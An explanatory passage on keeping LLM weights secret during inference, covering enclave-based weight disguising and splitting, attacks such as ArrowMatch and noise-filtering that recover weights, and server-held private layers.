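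For example, the enclave could multiply the weights 5 and 2 by a secret number, 3, and give the GPU 15 and 6. With the inputs 4 and 3, the GPU calculates 15 × 4 + 6 × 3 = 78, and the enclave divides by 3 to get 26. The enclave can also shuffle the neurons so that the GPU's operator doesn't know which result belongs to which neuron. In tests reported in *SecureInfer* (2025), a model split in this general way ran almost as fast as on an unprotected GPU.

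*Understanding the Security Boundary of Obfuscation-based On-Device LLM Protection* (2026) lists several variants, including NNSplitter, which alters about 0.002% of the weights and keeps the original values in the enclave. For a model with 8 billion weights, that would be about 160,000 values, which the enclave could easily wipe when a lease runs out. The wipe protects the model only if a thief cannot work out the wiped values from what is left.

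Attackers have repeatedly undone such disguises. Multiplying two weights by the same number changes both but not the ratio between them, and shuffling doesn't change it either. Many private models are retrained versions of public ones and still resemble them closely. An attack called ArrowMatch compares the disguised weights with those of a public model to find which ones match. A later defence, ArrowCloak, adds a mask to hide these similarities. It builds the mask from a small number of patterns so that the enclave can remove its effect with little computation, and *Hiding Directions, Leaking Structure* presents an attack that exploits this structure.

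Adding noise to the values the enclave sends to the GPU has a similar weakness. To remove the noise from the GPU's results, the enclave needs the product of the noise and the weights. Computing that product for new noise each time would take as much work as the original multiplication, so some designs prepare a limited set of noise patterns and mix them. *Vulnerabilities in Partial TEE-Shielded LLM Inference with Precomputed Noise* (2026) describes an attack that finds what the mixtures have in common, filters out the noise, and then undoes the shuffling layer by layer until it has recovered all the weights.

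In all these defences, splitting the model saves time only if the enclave does far less work to undo the disguise than the GPU does on its share of the model, and attackers can exploit the shortcuts that make this possible. Homomorphic encryption avoids this weakness but is much slower.

The owner can also keep the secret part on their own server, as in *Practical Secure Inference Algorithm for Fine-tuned Large Language Model* (2025). The user runs most of the model and sends encrypted values to the owner's server whenever the calculation reaches a private layer. The server multiplies them by its private weights and returns the encrypted result. The owner can stop a stolen copy from working by refusing these requests. Each private layer requires two messages, and communication accounts for most of the running time. The server has to disguise its private layers, because otherwise a user could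 work out a layer with 4,096 inputs from about 4,096 exact results. Even if the disguise works, a thief can take all the weights on the user's machine, so this method mainly suits owners who have added private training to a public model.
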